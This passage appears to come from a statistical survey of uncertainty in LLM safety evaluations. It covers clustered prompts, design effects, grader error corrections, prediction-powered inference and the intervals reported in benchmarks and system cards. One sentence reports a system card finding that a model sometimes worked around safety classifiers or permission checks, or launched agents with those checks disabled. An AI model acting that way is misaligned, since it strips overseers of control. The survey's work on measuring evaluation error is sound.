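On SWE-bench Verified, the pilot required no new evaluation runs because results from earlier systems were already public. Estimates from ten randomly chosen systems were within 3% of the typical increase in error for the other 119 when tasks came from two or more repositories, and estimates from three systems were nearly as accurate. Intervals widened using the pilot estimate had 94% to 95% coverage, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Resampling repositories from the evaluation itself gave 53% coverage with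 two repositories and 0% with one, because resampling a single repository produces no variation.

The prediction describes a typical system, and individual systems had quite different values of $\rho$. The GSM-Symbolic experiment also used only one model. In a safety evaluation, an evaluator who reuses an older model's $\rho$ assumes that the new model's failures cluster to a similar degree, which may be wrong if the two models have very different harm rates.

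#### Failure for pass@16

The correction worked less well for pass@16, the proportion of problems that the model solves in at least one of 16 attempts. The median pilot estimate of $\rho$ was 0.28, but estimates from single splits ranged from 0.00 to 0.61. Coverage after widening was 85% for 20 templates and 76% for 10.

Qiu offers two possible explanations. With only 16 attempts, each problem gives a single yes-or-no result for pass@16, which makes the variation between templates hard to estimate. The simple factor may also leave out features of the sampling plan that matter more for this score. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%, so too little pilot data was probably part of the problem.

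Qiu's first analysis made the correction look slightly better. It put different templates in the pilot and the test data, but many templates came from the same original question at different difficulty levels. Separating the original questions left pass@1 unchanged and lowered coverage for pass@16 from 87% to 85% and from 80% to 76%. The new pilots also contained fewer distinct questions, which may explain part of the drop.

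Safety evaluators use the same kind of score when they count a prompt as failed if any of several responses is harmful. Qiu recommends labeling intervals for such scores as uncalibrated. An evaluator who needs a reliable interval can also report the average harm rate per response.

### A good fit does not prove a common origin

Qiu also applied the method to the MATH-500 mathematics test, treating its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level as clusters. The pilot estimate of $\rho$ was 0.40, which implied that selecting clusters at random would give a standard deviation 3.14 times as large as using a fixed mix. The measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the intervals raised coverage from 58% to 95%.

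The design-effect formula works for any grouping that explains variance, including a grouping by difficulty, so this success does not require the problems in each group to share a hidden source. Ordinary intervals were already adequate when every evaluation kept the same mix of subjects and levels. To show that a shared source adds error, an evaluator must first fix that mix and then estimate $\rho$ for groups that would still change in a new evaluation.

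*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the measured correlation depends on how the questions are grouped. It examined score differences between nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. Grouping by subject gave a median $\rho$ of 0.001 and a maximum of 0.036. With clusters this large, these values correspond to design effects of 1.9 and 32. Grouping by difficulty gave a median of 0.019 and a maximum of 0.19, although similar difficulty does not mean that questions share a source. Random groups gave values near zero, as expected.

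The same mistake is possible with hazard categories. If a model has a harm rate of 14% for one hazard and 0% for another, results within each category will look correlated when compared with the overall average. If the list of categories is fixed, this is no reason to widen either category's interval. The correlation that matters is between prompts that share a scenario, after allowing for each category's own harm rate.

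### DiagnosticIQ and a value near 0.9

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about repairing industrial equipment, reports one of the highest published values of $\rho$. A program generated its 5,180 questions from 118 expert-written rules, about 45 per rule. Each question asks for the most relevant maintenance action. Questions from the same rule differ in the conditions they list, the correct action, the wrong options or the wording. Across 30 models, the reported $\rho$ averages 0.896 and ranges from 0.872 to 0.914. The average gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

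Other figures in the paper suggest a much lower correlation. If $\rho$ were 0.9 and average accuracy were 75%, the accuracies on individual rules would have a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, and most would be close to 0% or 100%. The observed standard deviation averages 22 points, and only 7.3% of rule-model combinations have an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. The paper also calculates intervals with each rule as one observation. These are 3.2 times as wide as ordinary intervals, which implies a design effect of about 10, a $\rho$ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500.

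The reported 0.9 is probably the reliability of the rule averages. This is the share of the variance between observed averages that reflects real differences between rules:

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m=45$ and $\rho=0.2$, the reliability is 0.92. Reliability rises with the number of questions per rule, even if the correlation between any two questions stays the same. Using reliability in place of $\rho$ in the design-effect formula therefore counts the cluster size twice.

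The paper's warning about its leaderboard still holds after this correction, because the rule-level intervals and tests do not use the 0.9. A paired test between the top two models gives a p-value of 0.15 if all 5,180 questions are treated as independent and 0.51 if each rule is treated as one observation. De Silva and colleagues attribute the uneven accuracy partly to models recognizing familiar types of rule. But their comparison with chance assumes that all rules are equally difficult, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the same pattern.

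### Why the values differ

Repeated answers to the same question are usually highly correlated, but the correlation depends heavily on how random the answers are. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that often requires web searches and other tools. For GPT-4o with search on the hardest questions, accuracy was 6.6% and the correlation $\rho$ was 0.30. For GPT-5 with search on the easiest questions, $\rho$ was 0.77. They treat a high value as a sign of a consistent agent, but it also means that extra runs add little information about other questions. The 3,392 runs of GPT-5 on 53 questions carry about as much information as 68 independent results. One of the paper's formulas for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, which would make the standard error about seven times too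 small here.

In an extreme case, *GYROval* gave models each of 225 vignettes 30 times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Answers to the same vignette were almost identical, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 1. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would therefore make the standard error too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

The correlation is lower when a cluster also mixes different models. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked four models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether each answer named a person. Each prompt's 20 answers, five from each model, formed a cluster, and $\rho$ was 0.258. The models ranged from naming someone in 9% of their answers to 38%, which added variation within every cluster.

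*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) used 200 groups of six comparisons between research ideas, with the comparisons in each group based on the same four proposals. Resampling whole groups made intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. If the design-effect formula applies, that corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.05 to 0.12.

| Source | What results in a cluster share | Cluster size | $\rho$ | Design effect |
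|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GYROval* | Vignette, repeated at temperature 0 | 30 | about 1 | about 30 |
| Qiu, GSM-Symbolic | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Question, repeated runs | 64 | 0.30–0.77 | 20–50 |
| Żatuchin | Prompt, answers from four models | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| De Silva and colleagues, recalculated | Maintenance rule | 45 | about 0.2 | about 10 |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Research context and proposals | 6 | 0.05–0.12 | 1.2–1.6 |
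| Qiu, SWE-bench Verified | Code repository | 20 | 0.034 | 1.6 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* | Subject | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 |

As expected, results in the table are most alike when they come from the same question or template, and much less alike when they share only a repository or subject. The design effects follow a different order because the cluster sizes differ.

Averaging repeated responses raises $\rho$ without making the score less precise. Qiu's 0.74 is a correlation between problems whose results are averages of 16 attempts. Suppose that single responses to different prompts from one scenario have a $\rho$ of 0.3, and the rest of the variance is random variation between responses. Averaging 16 responses per prompt divides that remainder by 16, so

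$$\rho_{16}=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7/16}=0.87.$$

The scenarios differ no more than before, but they account for a larger share of the total variance because that total is smaller. An evaluator cannot use 0.87 to correct a standard error based on single responses.

Effective sample size also depends on the outcome being measured. In an experiment on documents, Noonan found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating coverage at the median, but about 621 at the 95th percentile. A benchmark therefore has no single effective sample size that applies to accuracy, harm rate and every other score.

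A value near zero may also mean only that the study grouped results by the wrong clusters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) accounted for repeated prompts in Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and found the variance essentially unchanged, with a median ratio of 1.000. Arena users rarely enter exactly the same prompt, so there were few repeats to group. The result does not show whether similar requests in different words have related outcomes.

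### Safety prompts

Very few studies have measured $\rho$ on safety prompts, and there are no established values for separate hazard categories. Kaur assumes $\rho = 0.1$ when calculating design effects for red-team benchmarks.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) reports one of the few measurements of this correlation. The study sent 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models, five times each, and recorded refusals. The correlation between results on the same prompt was about 0.022. But this figure pools all 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so differences between models accounted for most of the variance. It doesn't measure how strongly a single model's results are correlated across five phrasings of one harmful request. Clustering by model had a much larger effect than clustering by prompt. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's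 models as for the others. The 95% interval for that ratio was 15 to 30 when the analysis clustered by prompt and 6 to 78 when it clustered by model.

Larsen's results allow a rough estimate of the correlation $\rho$ between repeated responses to the same prompt. For one small model, a single response had the same label as the majority of 20 responses for 92.5% of harmful prompts. If the labels were yes or no and each made up half of all responses, this would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.7 to 0.85. This estimate does not measure the correlation between responses to different phrasings of a prompt.

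The closest match to the running example is *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark with 24 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Its main score is the share of responses at level 2 or higher on its scale of harmful disclosure. The published effect sizes imply that this share was about 9% for Claude and 21% for GPT. If all 480 prompts were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would be about 9 points wide. The published interval, computed by resampling whole scenarios, is 18 points wide. This doubling in width implies a design effect of about 4 and a $\rho$ of about 0.16.

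The same calculation for four other pairs of models gives values from about 0.05 to 0.27. These values are approximate because they describe differences between models, come from only 24 scenarios, and ignore that both models in a pair answered the same prompts. If the models tended to fail on the same prompts, the true values would be higher. Based on these estimates, 0.3 seems a somewhat cautious but not extreme choice for the running example.

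Other safety benchmarks contain groups of related items large enough for even a moderate correlation to matter. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents avoid unsafe actions, has 1,249 items derived from 152 source cases, and it calculates its intervals by resampling whole cases. *HarmBench* (2024) found only 58 distinct behaviors among the 520 prompts in AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. With nine prompts per behavior, AdvBench would be equivalent to about 290 independent prompts if $\rho$ were 0.1 and about 150 if it were 0.3. Unequal groups would reduce both figures.

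## Experiments on grader error

Most of the calculations so far treat the grader's labels as correct. If the scores are meant to match human experts' verdicts, the grader's mistakes also count as error, and adding prompts does not remove a bias that all the categories share. For example, a grader that labels any mention of a weapon as harmful can raise the scores for violent crime, self-harm and hate together.

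### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no grader. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and specificity is the proportion of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless. "Truly" here means according to the human verdicts that the score is supposed to match. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the grader is expected to flag

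$$\text{observed rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

With an observed rate of 4%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated true rate is $0.02/0.88$, or 2.3%. Lowering the specificity by one point roughly halves the estimate, to 1.1%. Sensitivity matters much less for rare harms. Lowering it by ten points, to 0.80, raises the estimate only to 2.6%. The table applies the correction to three of the running example's categories, with a sensitivity of 0.90.

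| Specificity | Observed 1% | Observed 4% | Observed 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.98 | −1.1% | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.97 | −2.3% | 1.1% | 12.6% |

A negative estimate means the grader flagged fewer responses than expected from false alarms alone. This can happen by chance or because the assumed specificity is too low for that category.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the change from overstating to understating occurs at a true rate of 16.7%, so this grader would tend to overstate most harm rates in a safety evaluation. Comparisons between categories are less affected. If two categories have the same sensitivity and specificity, the false-alarm term cancels, and the true difference is the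 observed difference divided by 0.88.

### Twelve instructions for one grader

Small changes to a grader's instructions can change a harm rate far more than sampling error does. In an April 2026 experiment reported in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, using 12 sets of instructions. The instructions varied in whether they told the grader to assess each claim or the whole response, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 versions used the same definition of harm.

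DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For comparison, the ordinary 95% interval for a rate of 37.5% on 400 independent prompts extends 4.7 points either way. Rewording alone, with the same structure and persona, moved one model's rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

The effect was also very uneven across categories:

| Category | Prompts | Range across 12 instructions |
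|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0 points |

Averaged over the six models, the harm rate varied by about 12 points. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of the set, so their 39.6-point range could account for about 10 of those points. This estimate is approximate because the paper's category averages imply an overall harm rate of 9.4%, while its results by model imply 12.2%. But the changes clearly differed between categories, so subtracting one category's score from another's would not have removed them.

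Zhang had no human labels and so could not tell which instructions were right. The range shows that a harm rate means little unless the evaluator publishes the exact instructions. It is not a standard error, because the 12 versions were not a random sample of possible instructions.

### Why extra verdicts add little

Averaging several verdicts on each response reduces only the grader errors that vary from one verdict to the next. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation $\rho$ between a grader's verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones under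 the design-effect formula. Unlimited verdicts would be equivalent to $1/\rho$ independent ones, or at most two.

Ignoring this correlation can badly distort estimates of the grader's error rates. Some statistical models estimate these rates without human labels, from how often repeated verdicts disagree. A model of this kind that assumes independent verdicts produces a low error estimate for a consistent grader, even when the grader is consistently wrong. When Zhang and Martinez used such a model, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set.

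Using different graders helps only slightly more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per question. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, which gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx 2.2$$

effective votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would achieve.

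Two thirds of Kohli's questions had medium or high disagreement among the human annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. Neither study graded harmful content, but the same limit probably applies there, since adding graders won't correct errors about harm that they all make.

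### Error rates differ between categories

Human labels can reveal errors that all the graders share. The evaluator then has to decide whether to estimate one sensitivity and specificity for the whole evaluation or separate values for each category.

There is good evidence that grader quality depends on the topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated responses into five languages and checked whether each of six graders gave every version of a response the same safety verdict. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Among the five graders with a defined alpha in both groups of topics, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 on regulated advice and automated decisions, and from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence and similar harms. However,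 many of the violence responses were refusals, which are easy to grade, and alpha can be low because nearly all the verdicts are the same. The comparison also had no human labels, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, which has known correct answers. Fiedler measured grader quality by $J$, the denominator of the correction, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. $J$ is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. When the model Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3, $J$ was 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology.

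#### The bias of pooled error rates

Suppose the pooled specificity is higher than a category's own by $\delta$, and the sensitivity is the same. Substituting the pooled value into the correction gives an estimate that is too high by

$$\frac{\delta\,(1-\theta)}{J},$$

where $J$ uses the pooled values. With $J=0.88$ and a low harm rate, each point of difference in specificity biases the corrected rate by about 1.1 points. With $J=0.44$ it would be twice as much. More prompts do not reduce this bias, and neither does a larger pooled sample of human labels.

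Pooling a grader's error rates across models can reverse the models' ranking. In Fiedler's biology results, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the grader and the same error rates used for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49 points). The same algebra applies to pooling across categories.

#### The cost of separate error rates

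Separate rates avoid this bias but need many more labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of a corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $p$ is the observed rate on $n$ prompts, $q_0$ is the specificity estimated from $m_0$ truly harmless responses, and $q_1$ is the sensitivity estimated from $m_1$ truly harmful ones. Take the category with an observed rate of 4%, and suppose humans have checked 20 harmless and 20 harmful responses in each of the ten categories. The corrected rate has a standard error of 4.1 points with separate error rates and 2.5 points with pooled ones. Pooling therefore gives the smaller typical error unless the category's specificity differs from the pooled value by about three points or more. An interval that ignores the bias loses coverage well before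 that.

Very small samples can make separate correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommended items exist in a catalog. It estimated the specificity for one catalog from three labels, and three of that catalog's four corrected rates were below zero. Even 20 harmless responses are too few to estimate a specificity of 0.98, because two thirds of such samples would contain no false alarms.

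A reasonable compromise is to estimate specificity separately for each category with a few hundred harmless responses to check, and to pool sensitivity within groups of similar hazards, because harmful responses are scarcer. The running example has only 40 flagged responses, so the evaluator would need additional harmful responses from other models, and the grader may detect those at a higher or lower rate.

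The checked responses must also resemble the ones the correction will be used on. In Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the graders judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark's overall rate of unsafe responses under attack was 18.65%, about half of what false alarms alone would produce if every response were safe. The correction would give a large negative number, so these error rates cannot describe the full set of responses, possibly because the checked ones were unusually hard to judge. Maple and colleagues also warn that grader error may vary by hazard and not cancel out.

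### Prediction-powered inference by category

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Humans label a random sample of responses, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average excess on that sample from the grader's score:

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat y_j-y_j).$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the grader's verdict on checked response $j$, and $y_j$ is the human verdict. For example, if the grader flags 14% of responses overall and six of the 40 checked responses, while humans find four of those 40 harmful, the estimate is $14\%-5\%=9\%$.

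*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction. But the checked responses must be a random sample of those being scored. Lee and colleagues point out that their correction remains valid if the checked sample has a different share of harmful responses than the scored set, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. That matters for rare harms, because a random sample of 40 responses may contain no harmful ones.

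The basic method can do worse than ignoring the grader. Suppose a category has a true rate of 2.3%, and the grader described above has labeled 100 responses that humans haven't checked and 40 that they have. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the human labels alone give a standard error of 2.4 points. Prediction-powered inference gives 3.0, because the grader's false alarms are about as common as real harms. A variant called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight. The best weight here is about 0.36, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points.

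The evaluator has to estimate that weight, which is risky with only a category's own few labels. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) studied 72 comparisons between language-model responses, with up to 40 human-labeled items each. In tests where a second language model supplied the labels in place of humans, fitting the weight on so few labels made the intervals too narrow and reduced their coverage.

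They also show that averaging the corrections across tasks is biased when the grader's errors differ between tasks. Their alternative uses the other tasks to estimate how grader scores relate to human scores, then corrects any remaining error with the task's own labels. If that estimate is poor, the interval becomes wider but stays valid in large samples. For hazards, this means the score for one category can be estimated using data from the other nine without adding their biases.

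Emmenegger and colleagues prove that the translation can improve on an ideally weighted estimate only if the relationship between grader and human scores is not a straight line. A yes-or-no verdict has only two values, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points, so the translation can do no more than supply a good weight. There is more room for improvement when the grader rates harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

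Another version, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), uses a separate weight for each domain, but it aims to estimate the overall average more precisely. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) corrects each group's average and then pulls it toward the grader's predictions. This reduces total error across groups but, like the hierarchical models, does not guarantee coverage for each group.

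### Grader error in simultaneous bounds

None of these methods controls the chance that at least one of ten intervals misses its true value, so the evaluator still needs a Bonferroni correction or max-t bounds. The bootstrap must also account for uncertainty from the human-checked sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a worked example for a single rate. Humans had found that a grader correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap repetitions drew 82 scientific papers with replacement, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and corrected the rate for grader error.

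For ten categories, each repetition would go as follows:

1. Draw whole scenarios with replacement and recompute the ten observed rates.
2. Draw the human-checked responses with replacement, again keeping related responses together, and recompute the error rates.
3. Correct all ten harm rates, using the same draw of any pooled error rate in every category.
4. Record the largest standardized error, as for ordinary max-t bounds.

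Fiedler likewise draws the checked and unchecked items separately. If the checked responses come from the evaluation itself, they should stay with their scenarios in a single draw. Using the same draw of the pooled rates for all categories preserves the correlation those rates create between the categories' errors. With 200 harmless responses in the pooled check, the errors in the corrected rates of two categories like the one with a 4% score have a correlation of 0.20 with 100 prompts per category and 0.71 with 1,000.

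Resampling fails if the human check finds no grader errors, just as it fails for a category with no harmful responses. Upper bounds have a simpler solution. False alarms can only raise the observed rate, so the expected observed rate is at least sensitivity times $\theta$, and therefore

$$\theta\le\frac{\text{upper bound on the observed rate}}{\text{lower bound on sensitivity}}.$$

An upper bound on the harm rate requires no estimate of specificity. Suppose the prompts are independent and the grader caught 18 of 20 harmful responses in each of ten categories. If sensitivity is the same in every category, the evaluator can pool these results into 180 of 200 and divide the 5% error allowance into 1% for sensitivity and 0.4% for each category's observed rate. Sensitivity is then at least 84%. In a category with no flagged responses, the upper bound on the observed rate is 5.4%, so the harm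 rate is at most $5.4\%/0.84$, or 6.4%, compared with 5.2% if the grader were perfect. If sensitivity may differ between categories, each category needs its own two bounds, with 0.25% allocated to each. The lower bound on sensitivity then falls to 59%, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises to 9.9%.

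## What published safety evaluations report and support

Most published safety scores come without a confidence interval. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or only on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, usually given as a single number. Nearly all (94%) include an acknowledgement of uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. The review's worked example is AIR 2024, whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. Its developers checked the grader against human labels but reported refusal rates, such as 89%, without confidence intervals.

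Four reports that measure uncertainty measure quite different things. They are the AILuminate report by Ghosh and colleagues; OpenAI's safety report for a new model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); OpenAI's paper on safety training, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025); and the Microsoft study *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*.

| Report | Basis of the scores | Published uncertainty | Guarantee |
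|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazards | Band for grader error | None about other prompts |
| OpenAI, static jailbreak tests | Fixed attack prompts in three risk areas | 95% intervals | 95% for each interval alone |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 9,000 prompts, four responses to each | One standard error either way | About 68% for each bar alone |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, category rates | 106 to 329 harmful prompts in each of four categories | Wilson 95% intervals | 95% for each interval alone |
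| The same study, sexual content against each other category | The same prompts | Bootstrap intervals with a Bonferroni correction | 95% for all three differences together |
| The same study, six models compared | 600 public prompts | Tests with Holm's correction | 95% chance of declaring no false difference |

Only the last two rows protect a reader who looks at several results at once. The guarantees in the table also require independent prompts.

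### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate grades a system in each hazard by its rate of violating responses. Excellent requires a rate of at most 0.1%. The other grades depend on the ratio of the system's rate to a reference rate. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, up to 1.5 Good and up to 3 Fair, and anything higher is Poor. To set the reference rate, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the higher of their two rates in each hazard.

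Ghosh and colleagues calculate the uncertainty band around a score from the grader's two error rates, and they warn that the band can span several grades. The band does not include the other two sources of error, the sampling of prompts and the randomness of responses.

The omitted sampling errors are large enough to matter for individual hazards. If the prompts are independent, one violation in 1,000 prompts gives an exact 95% upper bound of 0.47% on the true violation rate for a single hazard, or 0.76% for each hazard if the bounds must hold for all 12 hazards at once. An Excellent grade therefore does not show that the true rate is below 0.1%. Showing that for all 12 hazards would take about 5,500 prompts per hazard, with no violations.

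MLCommons designed the grader to miss few violations, so it raises many false alarms. At a specificity of 99%, it would wrongly flag about ten of every 1,000 responses from a model that never gave a harmful one, and that model would fall short of the Excellent threshold.

The relative grades also have sampling error from the reference. With $x$ violations for the system, $x_0$ for the reference and $n$ prompts each, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

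$$\sqrt{\frac1x-\frac1n+\frac1{x_0}-\frac1n}.$$

Suppose a system gives 10 violating responses in 1,000 and the reference gives 20 in 1,000. The ratio is 0.5, which just earns Very Good. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 1.06, well into the Good range. Widening the intervals so that they hold jointly for all 12 hazards would extend this one to about 0.17 to 1.5. Both systems answer the same prompts, so their results are probably not independent and the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.

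Taking the higher of two rates also makes the reference slightly lenient for each hazard. If both open models had a true rate of 2% and independent errors, the higher measured rate would average about 2.25%.

Shared seeds would widen all these intervals. For a hazard with no violations, the simultaneous upper bound is 0.55% if the prompts are independent, but it would be 0.90% if they came in families of five with a $\rho$ of 0.3 under the beta-binomial model. MLCommons has the suppliers' templates, so it could measure this correlation.

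AILuminate counts every violation under the hazard of the prompt, so a hazard's score estimates how often responses to its prompts contain any kind of violation. For example, if a response to a defamation prompt gives advice on fraud, the violation lowers the defamation grade.

### Rates in system cards

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) reports separate results for many prompt categories. Its static jailbreak table covers biological, violence and cybersecurity risks and gives a 95% interval for each refusal rate. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Prompts from one attacker may share a strategy, so supporting a claim about new attackers would require treating each attacker as a cluster.

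OpenAI's choice of prompts affects comparisons between models more than sampling error does. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. That gap would be about four standard errors even with only 50 independent prompts per model. But OpenAI instructed the attackers to defeat earlier models, and it notes in its system card that lower scores for those models are to be expected. Prompts selected for one model's weaknesses make a different model look better even if the two are equally safe overall, and a confidence interval does not remove this bias.

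OpenAI built the card's main benchmarks around difficult conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

The card also concludes that Astra performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. Astra scored lower on image prompts about hate, and OpenAI describes this regression as "not statistically significant". This alone does not establish equal performance, because a small test can easily miss a real regression. To support a claim about every category, the evaluator could set the largest acceptable regression in advance and show that each category's regression is smaller. This is an intersection–union test, so it needs no correction for the number of categories, but it does require enough prompts. With 500 independent prompts per model and unsafe rates near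 3%, even identical scores would rule out only regressions larger than 1.8 percentage points.

Multi-turn attacks need a different unit of analysis. OpenAI counts the model as successful against a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. Qiu's correction for clustering worked poorly for pass@16, which is the same type of score, so a reliable interval for a single attempt would not carry over.

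The error bars in Yuan and colleagues' paper show one standard error either way, though they are easy to misread as 95% intervals. Assuming independent normal errors, the bars for all three prompt groups (benign, dual-use and malicious) would contain their true values at once in only about 32% of evaluations. Each prompt also had four separately graded responses, and a standard error that treated them as independent could be as little as half its correct size.

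Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarizes its harmful-request tests in words. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The summary also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions within the company, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled. A benchmark would need nearly 30,000 independent prompts with no failures to support a bound that low. However, the monitored rate includes only the cases that monitoring detected.

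Category lists also change between reports. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new category for illegal and controlled substances. Anthropic also separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating and merged two child-safety categories. These changes alter the number of bounds that must hold simultaneously and the weights in any overall average.

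### Kaur's audit of eight suites

Kaur calculated what finding no harmful responses can establish for tests of different sizes. The audit covers eight suites, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a Chinese subset of SafetyBench (2,100). The calculations use only the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they do not rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

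The table gives results for five sizes. The last column is the chance that a one-sided 5% test would detect a difference between models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, when each model is tested on the stated number of prompts.

| Independent prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% | Chance of detecting 1% against 0.5% |
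|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 14.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 22.6% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 59.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99% |

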